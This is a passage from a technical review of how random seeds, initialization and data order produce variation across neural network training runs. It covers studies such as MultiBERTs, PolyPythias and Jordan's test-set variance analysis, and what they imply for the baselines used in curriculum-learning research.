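These shares are rough because they come from only five pretraining seeds, but they suggest that no fixed allowance for pretraining variation would work for every measure. On HANS, most of the variation arose in fine-tuning, so the hundred runs of McCoy and colleagues probably captured most of it. On the pronoun task, a hundred fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would have missed most of the variation in accuracy.

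D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained models before any fine-tuning on StereoSet, a benchmark of social stereotypes. The models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, which differed in size, design and training data.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Five pretraining runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller version of BERT 25 times, changing the initialization and the order of the data each time. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized processors. They released all 25 models so that other researchers could study the variation without repeating the pretraining.

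"The MultiBERTs" also measured gender bias, using Winogender, a set of template sentences that covers 60 occupations. Five small classifiers were trained on top of each of the 25 BERT models, whose weights were kept fixed. Accuracy was fairly stable across the models, at 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this range came from the small classifiers, but a large part came from the pretraining seed.

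Sellam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by training each model for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Afterwards the models ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so the two distributions overlapped. A researcher with one untreated model at 0.1 and one treated model at 0.4 would have concluded that the treatment increased the bias. Comparing all 25 models before and after treatment showed a clear reduction (p = 0.001 by the multi-bootstrap, explained in a later section).

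Each treated model in this experiment started as one of the untreated models, so the researchers could compare the two directly. A pretraining curriculum would not allow this comparison.

Two models can also get similar scores while answering different questions correctly. On most of the standard language tasks, fine-tuned pairs of these models agreed on over 90% of the examples. Pairs from different pretraining seeds agreed 1–2% less on average than pairs from the same seed, and Sellam and colleagues found that this gap was much larger on tests from a different distribution.

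### Fifty runs of Pythia

Most current language models generate text from left to right, whereas BERT fills in missing words. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs for left-to-right models. It covers five sizes of an existing model, Pythia (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), and adds nine seeds to the one already available for each size. Every run processed about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 143,000 steps.

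The seed changed the initialization and the data order. It also changed the contents of each training sequence, because this code shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. The simplest kind of shuffling experiment would keep the sequences the same and change only their order.

The models were tested on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the median and middle half of the ten runs were plotted for each size. Every size did better than chance on four benchmarks: ARC (Easy) and SciQ, which ask science questions, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), and PIQA (physical common sense). Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds on ARC (Easy) and SciQ. On ARC (Challenge), LogiQA, WinoGrande and WSC, all five sizes did about as well as guessing. A narrow spread on those four would be little evidence that the networks had learned the same thing, as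 with the failed RTE runs in fine-tuning.

Training also followed a similar course from run to run. Most of the improvement came after about 1,000 steps, and the larger models ended up better than the smaller ones regardless of seed. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language-model pretraining is largely stable, and their accuracy curves support this.

The individual answers were much less stable, even between runs with nearly the same accuracy. On ARC (Easy) and SciQ, Cohen's kappa between a run and the run with seed 0 was about 0.5 at the end of training. Kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, p_e is 0.25 and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give different answers to about 38% of the questions.

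The paper also claims that the models' internal representations remain similar across seeds, but its evidence doesn't directly show that the models use the same mechanisms. The evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that try to read properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations. The probes worked about equally well for every seed, so the same information was available in each network, but two networks can use the same information differently. The researchers also compared each checkpoint of a run with the next to track how fast the representations changed. Similar curves for two seeds mean that the networks changed at a similar pace, but they could still have ended up with different representations.

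### The two outlier runs

Two of the fifty runs went wrong, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters. These runs, with seeds 3 and 4, were the only ones in which Van der Wal and colleagues found final scores more than two standard deviations from the mean for that model size and benchmark.

That rule wouldn't be convincing alone. If the scores were normally distributed, about five of the 200 (ten seeds × five sizes × four benchmarks) would fall outside the limits by chance. These two runs were also the only ones with sudden spikes in their training loss, which is stronger evidence that something went wrong.

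The same two runs also stood out in statistics of the weights. For each model size, the researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted each run's checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state early, failed to make the usual transition out of it, and later returned to earlier states. These irregularities appeared well before the benchmark scores dropped. Even so, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, so the method wouldn't have saved much computing time.

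Seed 4 was the worse of the two runs. The paper lists a value for each seed, labeled a regression coefficient, but the values look like predicted scores, since they add up to zero. By these values, seed 4 is about 2.8 standard deviations below average and seed 3 only about 0.6 below. With ten runs, no score can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so seed 4 accounts for most of the spread at this size. A curriculum study that happened to use such a run as its shuffled baseline would probably report a large benefit from the curriculum.

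### Larger models

There is much less evidence for larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* compares models with 1.3 billion parameters using eight seeds. At 3 billion parameters, three seeds had a spread of 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

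The loss varies less. For models with 300 million parameters, its standard deviation across seeds is about 0.008. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.011, so if a curriculum run beat one shuffled run by 0.01, the gap would be within the normal range of seed variation. These are isolated figures from different setups, so they indicate only the rough scale of the variation. Toy models need so little compute that they can be trained far more often, as in the 278 pretraining runs on synthetic geography described in a later section.

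### Jordan's argument that the test set is to blame

An unreliable test can give different scores to networks that are equally good. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable benchmarks, rather than large differences in bias between the models, explain why their gender-bias scores varied a lot between seeds.

Jordan (2023) makes a more general version of the argument in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, for 64 passes through the data each time. The average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He argues that these runs would have been almost equally accurate on an unlimited supply of new images.

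Some test images are borderline, meaning that some runs classify them correctly and others don't. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of runs classified one such image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. Each run's result on a borderline image is in effect the toss of a biased coin. A run that happens to get unusually many of these images right has a high test score, but this doesn't make it more accurate on new images.

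To separate chance from real differences in quality, let eᵢ(h) be 1 if network h gets test example i wrong and 0 otherwise. The network's error rate on a test set S of n examples, err_S(h), is the average of the eᵢ(h). Its true error rate, err(h), is its error rate on the whole distribution. The variance of err_S(h) over seeds is the sum of the variances of the eᵢ(h) and the covariances of all ordered pairs of different examples, all divided by n². Zhou, Nie and colleagues applied this formula to HANS.

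Jordan's next step is to average this variance over all the test sets of size n that someone might have collected. Take two examples drawn independently. A given network gets both wrong with probability err(h)², so over all networks the probability is E[err(h)²]. If errors on different examples were unrelated across seeds, it would be (E[err(h)])². The difference between these two quantities is the average covariance, and it is also, by definition, the variance of err(h). There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of examples, which gives

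E_S[Var[err_S(h)]] = (1 − 1/n) Var[err(h)] + (1/n) E_x[Var[e_x(h)]].

The first term on the right comes from true differences between the networks. The second comes from the coin tosses and shrinks as the test set grows. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true variance:

n/(n − 1) × (Var[err_S(h)] − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)),

where εᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong. A researcher only needs to record which examples each run got right. The estimate is noisy with a handful of runs, however, and can even come out negative.

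For the CIFAR-10 runs, independent random errors on individual test images would alone produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan estimates the true standard deviation at 0.033 points, so the variance observed on the test set was about 20 times the estimated true variance.

The same calculation, applied to the figures from Zhou, Nie and colleagues in the previous section, implies a true standard deviation of about 0.16 points for BERT on MNLI, against the observed 0.24. On HANS, the true and observed values are practically the same.

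### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Jordan also tested the idea without a formula, by splitting the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves of 5,000 and scoring every network on both. Networks that are truly better should do well on both halves, while those that were only lucky on the first half should be average on the second.

After 64 passes through the training data, the networks' scores on the two halves of the test set were almost unrelated. The best of the 60,000 networks on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Someone who trained many networks and kept the one with the highest test score would have gained almost nothing.

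After only four passes, by contrast, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the estimated true one was 0.52. Networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. These networks had not finished learning, and some had got further than others. A curriculum study that stopped early could therefore find real differences in progress that would disappear by the end of training.

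Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task MRPC. For the smaller model, the standard deviation in test accuracy was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the larger model's spread was therefore real, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning it is unstable on small datasets. Choosing the best of many seeds is worthwhile if some runs have partly failed, but otherwise it mostly selects runs that happened to score well on that test set.

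Jordan links the coin tosses to class-wise calibration. Among images that 35% of the trained networks label "cat", for example, about 35% are cats. He proves that, for a task with two classes, calibration makes the expected variance due to the test set equal to the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation of test accuracy would be about 0.7 points even if every network had the same true accuracy. The formula closely predicted the variation in 511 two-class tasks that he constructed from CIFAR-10.

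It is less clear that the result applies to language-model pretraining. Jordan's networks saw each image 64 times, whereas the Pythia models went through their data about once. Van der Wal and colleagues also give figures that point the other way. They rescaled the scores on each of the four informative benchmarks to have a variance of 1 over seeds, then averaged the four for each run. If luck on each benchmark were independent, the averages would have a variance of about 0.25. The reported variances were between 0.58 and 0.84 for the four smaller sizes, which implies an average correlation between benchmarks of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. (At 410 million parameters the variance was 0.98, but the outliers explain that.)

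Pythia runs that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Independent noise on each benchmark wouldn't produce this pattern, so some runs seem to have been better overall. But ten seeds per size is a small sample, and the differences may still have been small in absolute terms.

### Shifted test sets

Jordan says his argument may not hold when training is unstable, as with the larger BERT, or when the test set comes from a different distribution. He trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and estimated the true standard deviation of their accuracy on five test sets.

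| Test set | Estimated true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new images meant to match the originals) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (includes many sketch-like images) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 0.257 |

The true variance was about 57 times as large on sketches as on the ordinary validation images. Among 50 runs, at least two would usually differ by more than a percentage point in true accuracy on sketches. Jordan doesn't know why the variance is so much larger there.

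A network's score on one shifted test set generally didn't predict its score on another. Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch shared 14% of their variance, probably because both contain sketches, but no other pair among the five test sets shared as much as 1%. It therefore doesn't make sense to call some seeds more robust overall than others.

Test-set noise can't explain the pixelation result of D'Amour and colleagues either. The corrupted test set has 50,000 images, as many as the ordinary one. Even if getting each image right were an independent toss of a fair coin, which would give the most noise, the standard deviation would be 0.22 points, and they observed 2.4. But on the ordinary ImageNet images, they found no more variation in a permutation test than random errors would produce (p = 0.203), as Jordan would predict.

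Variation within small subgroups needs more careful interpretation. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten classifiers of skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more within certain skin types than overall. To check whether this was chance, they shuffled the skin-type labels to create random groups of the same sizes. The variation for type II, with 437 images, was compatible with chance (p = 0.29). The variation for type IV, with 798 images, was less compatible with chance (p = 0.03), but they had tested several groups and describe the result as exploratory.

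### How far the argument reaches mechanisms

Jordan's main result is that fully trained networks have nearly the same accuracy on new examples from the training distribution, but they may still compute different functions. If the networks are calibrated, two of them should disagree on about as many examples as one of them gets wrong, even if their true accuracies are identical. In a longer version of his CIFAR-10 experiment, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images.

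The argument does matter for mechanism studies that average a measure over examples. Suppose a researcher switches off one component of a network and records the average effect over 100 prompts. If the effect on each prompt varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, independently of the other prompts, this variation alone gives the average a standard deviation of 3 points. If the observed standard deviation of the average were 3.2 points, true differences between the networks would have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. If it were 10, they would have one of about 9.5. Jordan's formula still applies, because its proof doesn't require the measure to be an error rate. The researcher could also split the prompts in half and check whether the networks rank in the same order on both halves.

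A measure that depends only on the weights uses no test examples, so none of its spread can come from having a limited test set. A larger test set makes the measurement of each network more precise, but it doesn't shrink the true differences between networks. Learning how large those differences are requires training more networks.

The spread between runs belongs in the random-order baseline whatever its source, because curriculum and shuffled runs are evaluated on the same finite test set. Jordan's advice that a single run per configuration can be enough applies to in-distribution accuracy after stable, complete training. Claims about mechanisms usually rest on other measures, including the out-of-distribution tests on which he found real differences between runs.

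### The spread by quantity measured

The table lists figures from this section and the earlier ones. The range between the best and worst runs tends to grow with the number of runs, so it isn't directly comparable with a standard deviation (SD).

| Quantity | Runs | Spread over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss** | | |
| Language-model loss | Models with 300 million parameters | SD about 0.008 |
| Bits per byte of text | 30 runs of a small language model (*King Wen*) | Range 0.041 |
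| **Benchmark average** | | |
| StereoSet, overall score | 5 pretraining runs of large BERT (D'Amour and colleagues) | Range 3.35 points |
| Greek reasoning, average accuracy | 3 fine-tuning runs (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | Range 7.7 points |
| **Single benchmark, in distribution** | | |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 60,000 runs (Jordan) | SD 0.15 points; estimated true SD 0.03 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 50 runs (D'Amour and colleagues) | SD 0.11 points |
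| MNLI accuracy | 100 runs from 5 pretraining seeds (D'Amour and colleagues) | Range 1.0 point |
| **Single benchmark, grammar** | | |
| BLiMP accuracy | 3 runs with 3 billion parameters | Spread of 1.6 points |
| **Out-of-distribution test** | | |
| ImageNet-Sketch accuracy | 1,000 runs (Jordan) | Estimated true SD 0.26 points |
| Pixelated ImageNet accuracy | 50 runs (D'Amour and colleagues) | SD 2.4 points |
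| HANS, subject and object swapped | 100 fine-tuning runs (McCoy and colleagues) | SD 17 points; range 0% to 66% |
| Winogender bias correlation | 25 pretraining runs (Sellam and colleagues) | About 0.1 to 0.7 |

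## How much of the spread comes from initialization and how much from data order

In most of the experiments so far, a new seed changed both the initialization and the data order. A curriculum changes only the order, so the random-order runs it is compared with could all share its initialization. Experiments that vary the two factors separately suggest that sharing an initialization often reduces the spread between runs less than one would expect.

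### The crossed design

In a crossed design, a researcher chooses several initializations and several data orders and trains a network for every pair. Five initializations and four orders take 20 runs. If M_ij is the measure on the network trained from initialization i with order j, then

M_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij.

Here μ is the mean over all runs. The initialization effect a_i is the mean of the runs from initialization i, minus μ. The order effect b_j is the mean of the runs with order j, minus μ. The interaction c_ij is what remains of the result after subtracting μ, a_i and b_j, and it depends on the pairing of initialization and order.

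An interaction can be large even when the other two effects are zero. Suppose four runs get these scores on a test of mechanism:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization A | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Initialization B | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both initializations and both orders average 50, so every a_i and b_j is zero. The interaction is +30 or −30 in every cell. A researcher who used only initialization A would find order 1 ahead by 60 points, while one who used only initialization B would find it behind by 60. The effect of order is large but depends on the initialization, and neither order is better on average.

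If a program draws the initialization and the order independently at random, the variance of M splits into three parts:

Var(M) = σ_I² + σ_O² + σ_IO²,

for the initialization, the order and the interaction. Fixing the initialization and varying the order leaves a variance of σ_O² + σ_IO² on average, because the interaction still changes from one order to the next. Fixing the order and varying the initialization leaves σ_I² + σ_IO². These two variances add up to more than the total, and the excess is σ_IO². In the example, each of them is 900, and so is the total.

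With only one run per cell, c_ij also includes any other randomness, such as differences in hardware rounding. Separating this randomness from a true interaction requires repeating some cells with exactly the same seeds.

### A grid of BERT runs from 2020

The best-known crossed experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times. They paired each of 25 initializations with each of 25 data orders on three small datasets (MRPC, RTE and CoLA), for 625 runs per dataset. On SST, a larger set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, they used 15 of each. The initialization seed set only the 2,048 weights of the new output layer, 0.0006% of the network.

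For each initialization, they calculated the standard deviation of the score across its data orders, then averaged the results. They did the same for each data order across its initializations. The table gives these averages in points, with the CoLA correlation multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Training examples | Initialization fixed, order varies | Order fixed, initialization varies | Both vary |
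|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that initialization and data order contribute about equally to the spread. On MRPC, using the same initialization for every run reduced the standard deviation only from 6.1 to 5.8.

On MRPC, squaring the published standard deviations gives single-factor variances of 33.6 and 34.8, which add up to 68.4, but the total variance is 37.2. The excess of 31.2 is 84% of the total. The same calculation gives 86% on RTE and 68% on CoLA. These shares are rough, because the published figures are averages of standard deviations rather than of variances. The shares also include hardware noise and possibly dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Still, most of the variation on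 these datasets doesn't seem to come from either factor alone.

Much of the spread probably reflects failed runs. On the three small datasets, some runs ended near a majority classifier's score, and on MRPC and RTE the scores for the best and worst seeds formed two separate clusters. The grid may therefore show more about which pairings of initialization and data order made training fail than about what successful runs learned. The spread on SST was far smaller, but its 0.28 points equal about two and a half of the 873 test examples.

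Dodge and colleagues also claimed that some seeds are better than others. They compared the best initialization on each dataset with the worst, did the same for data orders, and got p-values below 0.05 in all eight comparisons. But they picked the best and worst after seeing the results. If there were no real differences among 25 groups of 25 runs, comparing the highest group with the lowest would typically give a p-value of about 0.008, or about 0.02 for the 15 groups on SST. Five of the eight published p-values are near these levels. The other three are better evidence of a real difference: initialization on MRPC (2 × 10⁻⁶) and RTE (3 × 10⁻⁴), and data order on SST (1 × 10⁻⁵).

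Their most surprising claim was that some initializations do well on every task. All four tasks have two possible answers, so the same starting weights fit the output layer for each. Initialization seed 12 came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. If the rankings were random, a seed chosen in advance would do at least this well about once in 39,000 times. They picked this seed after seeing the results, from many seeds and many possible patterns, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance alone still seems an unlikely explanation. Seed 12 may have ranked high because fewer of its runs failed, since three of the four tasks were prone to failed runs.

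### Either factor can change which rule a network learns

In a more recent experiment, all the networks learned their task. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested. The out-of-distribution test used strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are badly nested, so a network scores 0% if it only counts parentheses and 100% if it checks the nesting.

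They trained networks in 18 configurations, which differed in the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They trained each configuration with every combination of five initialization seeds and three shuffle seeds, for 270 networks in all. The shuffle seed set a new order for the 200,000 examples on each of five passes. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution.

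Li and colleagues measured each factor separately by holding the other fixed and recording the range of out-of-distribution accuracy across runs. They used only three of the five initializations so that every range covered three runs. The two factors produced similar distributions of ranges. Many of the ranges were ten points or more, and the largest for each factor was over 90 points. Changing either the shuffle or the initialization could therefore be enough to turn a network that mostly counted into one that mostly checked nesting.

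The 90-point figures are the extremes of many comparisons, so they don't describe a typical network. For example, in the 60 single-layer networks with weight decay, every combination of seeds led to the counting rule. How much data order matters depends on the network and the training settings. The ranges also can't separate a main effect from an interaction. In the 2-by-2 example above, changing either factor alone moved the score by 60 points even though both main effects were zero.

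### Why the sources don't add up

*The FID Lottery* gives the clearest recent measurements, though for an image generator rather than a language model. The researchers used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real photographs. A lower score is better. They varied the initialization, the data order and the noise drawn during training one at a time, with 24 or 25 runs per condition, and scored each run by averaging the FID of ten sets of images.

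| What varied between runs | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 0.438 | 0.192 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 | 0.113 |
| Initialization only | 0.294 | 0.086 |
| Data order only | 0.221 | 0.049 |
| Nothing (same seed repeated) | 0.047 | 0.002 |

Standard deviations don't add, even when the sources are independent. The three single-source standard deviations here sum to 0.851, nearly twice the actual spread. Variances would add if the sources didn't interact, but here they sum to 0.248, which is 0.056 more than the total variance. Interactions would explain the excess, because each single-source variance includes that source's interactions with the others, so the sum counts each interaction more than once.

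The excess of 0.056 isn't firm evidence by itself. Its standard error is about 0.07, because a variance estimated from 25 runs has a standard error of nearly 30% of its value. Each condition that varied a single source also held the other two at only one setting, and a different setting might have given a different spread.

A crossed experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence of an interaction. The researchers paired ten initializations with 15 combinations of data order and training noise, for a total of 150 runs, two of which failed. They then ranked the initializations within each combination. Agreement between the rankings was 0.41, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The initialization that was best on average came first in only 5 of the 15 combinations, although the worst came last in 8. Some initializations were therefore somewhat better than others,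 but the same one could rank in the top three in one combination and the bottom three in another.

The rankings of the 15 combinations agreed even less. Agreement across the ten initializations was between 0.11 and 0.13, and random rankings would give about 0.10. Knowing that a shuffle and its noise had worked well with one initialization was almost no help in predicting how they would work with another. Order and noise changed together in this experiment, so it can't show which of them interacted with the initialization.

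This matters for curricula because a claim about an ordering rule usually implies that the rule has a similar effect from many initializations. In the notation above, the claim is about b_j, averaged over the orders that the rule allows. In *The FID Lottery*, ordinary shuffles had almost no such effect, even though changing the shuffle alone produced half the full standard deviation. A curriculum tested from one initialization could easily appear to have a similar effect across initializations when its order only happened to work well with that one.

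### Runs that differ only in their data order

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found a large effect that they attribute to data order alone. They took image networks pretrained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with captions, and fine-tuned them to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. They trained each configuration from five seeds and tested it on three kinds of object not used in fine-tuning.

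A vision transformer fine-tuned on irregular closed curves usually scored close to 100% on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, but one of its five seeds did much worse on all three. Most seeds of a ResNet fine-tuned on handwritten characters scored above 80%, but two of the five did much worse. Tartaglini and colleagues write that batching was the only source of randomness, since every run started from the same pretrained weights. They conclude that the order of the examples determined whether a network found the solution that generalizes.

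If the runs differed only in batching, the experiment shows that different shuffles of the data can lead from the same starting point to very different behaviour. But the researchers also added a linear classifier to each pretrained network. Such layers usually start from random weights, so the conclusion holds only if the classifier started from the same weights in every run. The BERT grid shows that an output layer's starting weights can have a non-negligible effect.

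Even on the most favourable reading, the experiment doesn't show that any ordering rule would help. It doesn't show what the failed orders had in common, or whether they would also fail from different pretrained weights. One bad run in five is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Only two of the eight CLIP configurations had the split on all three unfamiliar kinds of object.

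The low scores also don't necessarily mean that the networks failed to learn the relation. In another of Tartaglini and colleagues' configurations, median accuracy on the irregular curves was 55.3%, close to chance. But the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a network's scores separate the two classes regardless of the cut-off, was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores contained much of the relevant information, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Misplaced cut-offs could also explain some of the gap between seeds.

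Language-model pretraining also provides evidence that data order alone produces substantially different networks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) combined the predictions of several models that differed only in seed, which helps only if the models make different errors. Varying the data order alone gave most of the benefit, and so did varying the initialization alone. The models made repeated passes through just 200 million tokens, whereas most large language models see most of their data only once or a few times. The benefit also measures differences in the models' predictions, which may not correspond to large differences in mechanism.

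Researchers can study the two factors separately without pretraining their own models. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used three public 160-million-parameter PolyPythias runs in which only the data seed varied and three in which only the weight seed varied. They estimated which training examples moved a model closest to its final weights. Texts about literature contributed more early in training and texts about science and technology contributed more later, a pattern that was broadly consistent across the 18 training runs they examined. Some features of training may therefore stay stable when either factor changes. The six runs don't cross the two factors, so they can't be used to estimate the interaction between them. The next section describes a ten-by-ten pretraining grid that can be used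 to estimate it.

### Why a tiny change can be enough

Changing the data order alters every step of training, but much smaller changes can also make two runs diverge. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen changed a single first-layer weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, roughly one part in ten million, and kept everything else the same. For both an image classifier and a small language model, this change produced about as much variation in performance as any other source of randomness they tested.

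A simplified calculation shows how such a small change can grow. Suppose two runs use the same batches but their weights differ by a small amount δ. After one step of size η, the difference is approximately δ − ηHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The difference grows in directions where the loss surface curves downwards. If it grew by 1% per step, a difference of one part in ten million would be as large as the weights after about 1,600 steps. An initial difference a thousand times larger would reach that size only about 700 steps sooner.

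Growth isn't so regular in practice, but this helps explain why very different sources of randomness can produce similar spreads. Once two runs have moved into different valleys of the loss surface, the size of the change that first separated them no longer matters much. Summers and Dinneen likewise conclude from their results that any source of randomness that changes the weights at all will cause at least as much variation as the instability of training itself.

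Most of this sensitivity may be confined to the start of training. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) perturbed one copy of a network during training and measured the loss barrier between it and an unperturbed copy at the end. The loss barrier is the rise in loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. At the start of training, a perturbation as small as 0.01% of the weights led to a large barrier. The same perturbation had a much smaller effect 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large perturbations produced any barrier. The direction of the perturbation made little difference at the start but mattered later.

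A barrier means that the runs ended in different places on the loss surface, but they may still use the same mechanisms. If the earliest steps are the most sensitive, the first few batches may cause much of the difference between two shuffled runs. A curriculum that begins with easy examples changes those batches, so it could plausibly have an effect. But it would be easy to mistake the ordinary result of changing the first batches for an effect of the examples being easy.

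Hardware rounding can also cause the initial difference. In *The FID Lottery*, the final weights of runs with the same seed typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, and by 33% in one case. But the standard deviation of their scores was only 0.047, about a ninth of the full spread. Much of that 0.047 could come from the choice of generated images, since scoring one fixed network on ten random sets of images would give a standard deviation of about 0.04.

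This result is hard to reconcile with the single-weight experiment, where a similarly tiny disturbance produced nearly the full spread. The two papers used different kinds of network, training settings and scores, any of which could explain the disagreement. It isn't safe to assume that hardware noise is always negligible or that it always matters. A researcher can check whether it matters for a particular measure M by repeating a training run several times with the same seed and hardware. If M barely changes, rounding can't explain the differences between orders.

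Fixing the initialization doesn't remove the need for several orders. Two shuffles give the network different first batches, which is a far larger disturbance than rounding. The variance that remains includes both the effect of order and its interaction with initialization, and in the BERT grid it was nearly all of the original variance. Several shuffles from one initialization show how much M varies from that starting point, but because of the interaction, a curriculum could look better there and worse elsewhere. A general claim about an ordering rule therefore needs several initializations as well as several orders, even if the researcher pairs curriculum and shuffled runs that share an initialization.

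## Runs with the same score and different internal computations

Most of the spreads reported so far are in scores, which don't show where the computations of two networks differ. Yang and Park pretrained a small language model 278 times, then altered some of the networks' internal activations to see whether their abilities changed. Other researchers have used tasks with known competing solutions, so they could check which solution each network had learned.

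### 278 models of one world

Yang and Park's training text describes the positions of 5,175 cities through seven kinds of geometric statement, such as the distance between two cities. It identifies each city by a code, such as p_6400, and never gives the cities' coordinates. To predict the statements well, a network has to infer roughly where the cities are. Each of the 278 runs trained a six-layer transformer for 656,000 steps, and its seed set both the initialization and the data order.

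They then fine-tuned every network on a new task. Given four cities, the network had to output the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10° counted as correct. In each fine-tuning question, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. A network should be able to answer the mixed questions if it has a single map of the world, but not if it has two unconnected maps.

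All the final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization, because networks whose pretraining text never linked the two groups had scored as high as 0.20. Of the 278 runs, 216 didn't generalize. Of the rest, 47 scored up to 0.30, 12 between 0.30 and 0.40, and three 0.40 or more. On new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, the median run scored 0.89, so most of the networks that failed on mixed questions had still learned the task.

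Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which runs would generalize. Its correlation with accuracy on the mixed questions was −0.41, and the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two of the best 15. Yang and Park also compared 266 of the runs at the point where each first reached the same loss. Accuracy at that point still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and it correlated at 0.84 with the scores of the finished runs.

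Some of this variation could have come from fine-tuning, which has its own seed. To check, they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with 14 seeds each, and the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in accuracy. But they had picked the seven to cover the full range of scores, which exaggerates the differences between networks. When they repeated the test on 43 random networks, with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%, which is the better estimate for a typical set of runs.

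### The ten-by-ten grid

Yang and Park also ran a crossed experiment like the one in the previous section, this time for pretraining. They took ten runs with a wide range of scores and paired each run's initialization with the data order of every other run. They then pretrained and fine-tuned a network for each of the 90 new combinations.

Initializations from high-scoring runs did not tend to do well with other data orders, as they should have if some initializations were good in themselves. The correlation between a run's original score and the average score of its initialization with the other nine orders was −0.12. The corresponding correlation for data orders was 0.02. The best of the ten runs had originally scored about 0.41, but its initialization averaged 0.15 with other orders, and its order averaged 0.18 with other initializations. One of the best new combinations scored 0.35, although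 its two parts came from runs that had scored 0.13 and 0.30.

Recombining the parts of old runs gave results much like drawing new seeds. Of the 90 new combinations, 16% scored above 0.205, compared with 22% of the original 278 runs. This suggests that most of the variation comes from the interaction between initialization and data order.

However, the grid can't rule out moderate main effects. Each correlation is based on ten points, so the 95% interval around 0.02 runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. The grid also has only one run per cell, as Yang and Park point out, so other randomness is mixed in with the interaction. Estimates of the variance shares from the published grid should exclude the ten original runs, because they were chosen for their scores.

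### Copying a representation from one run to another

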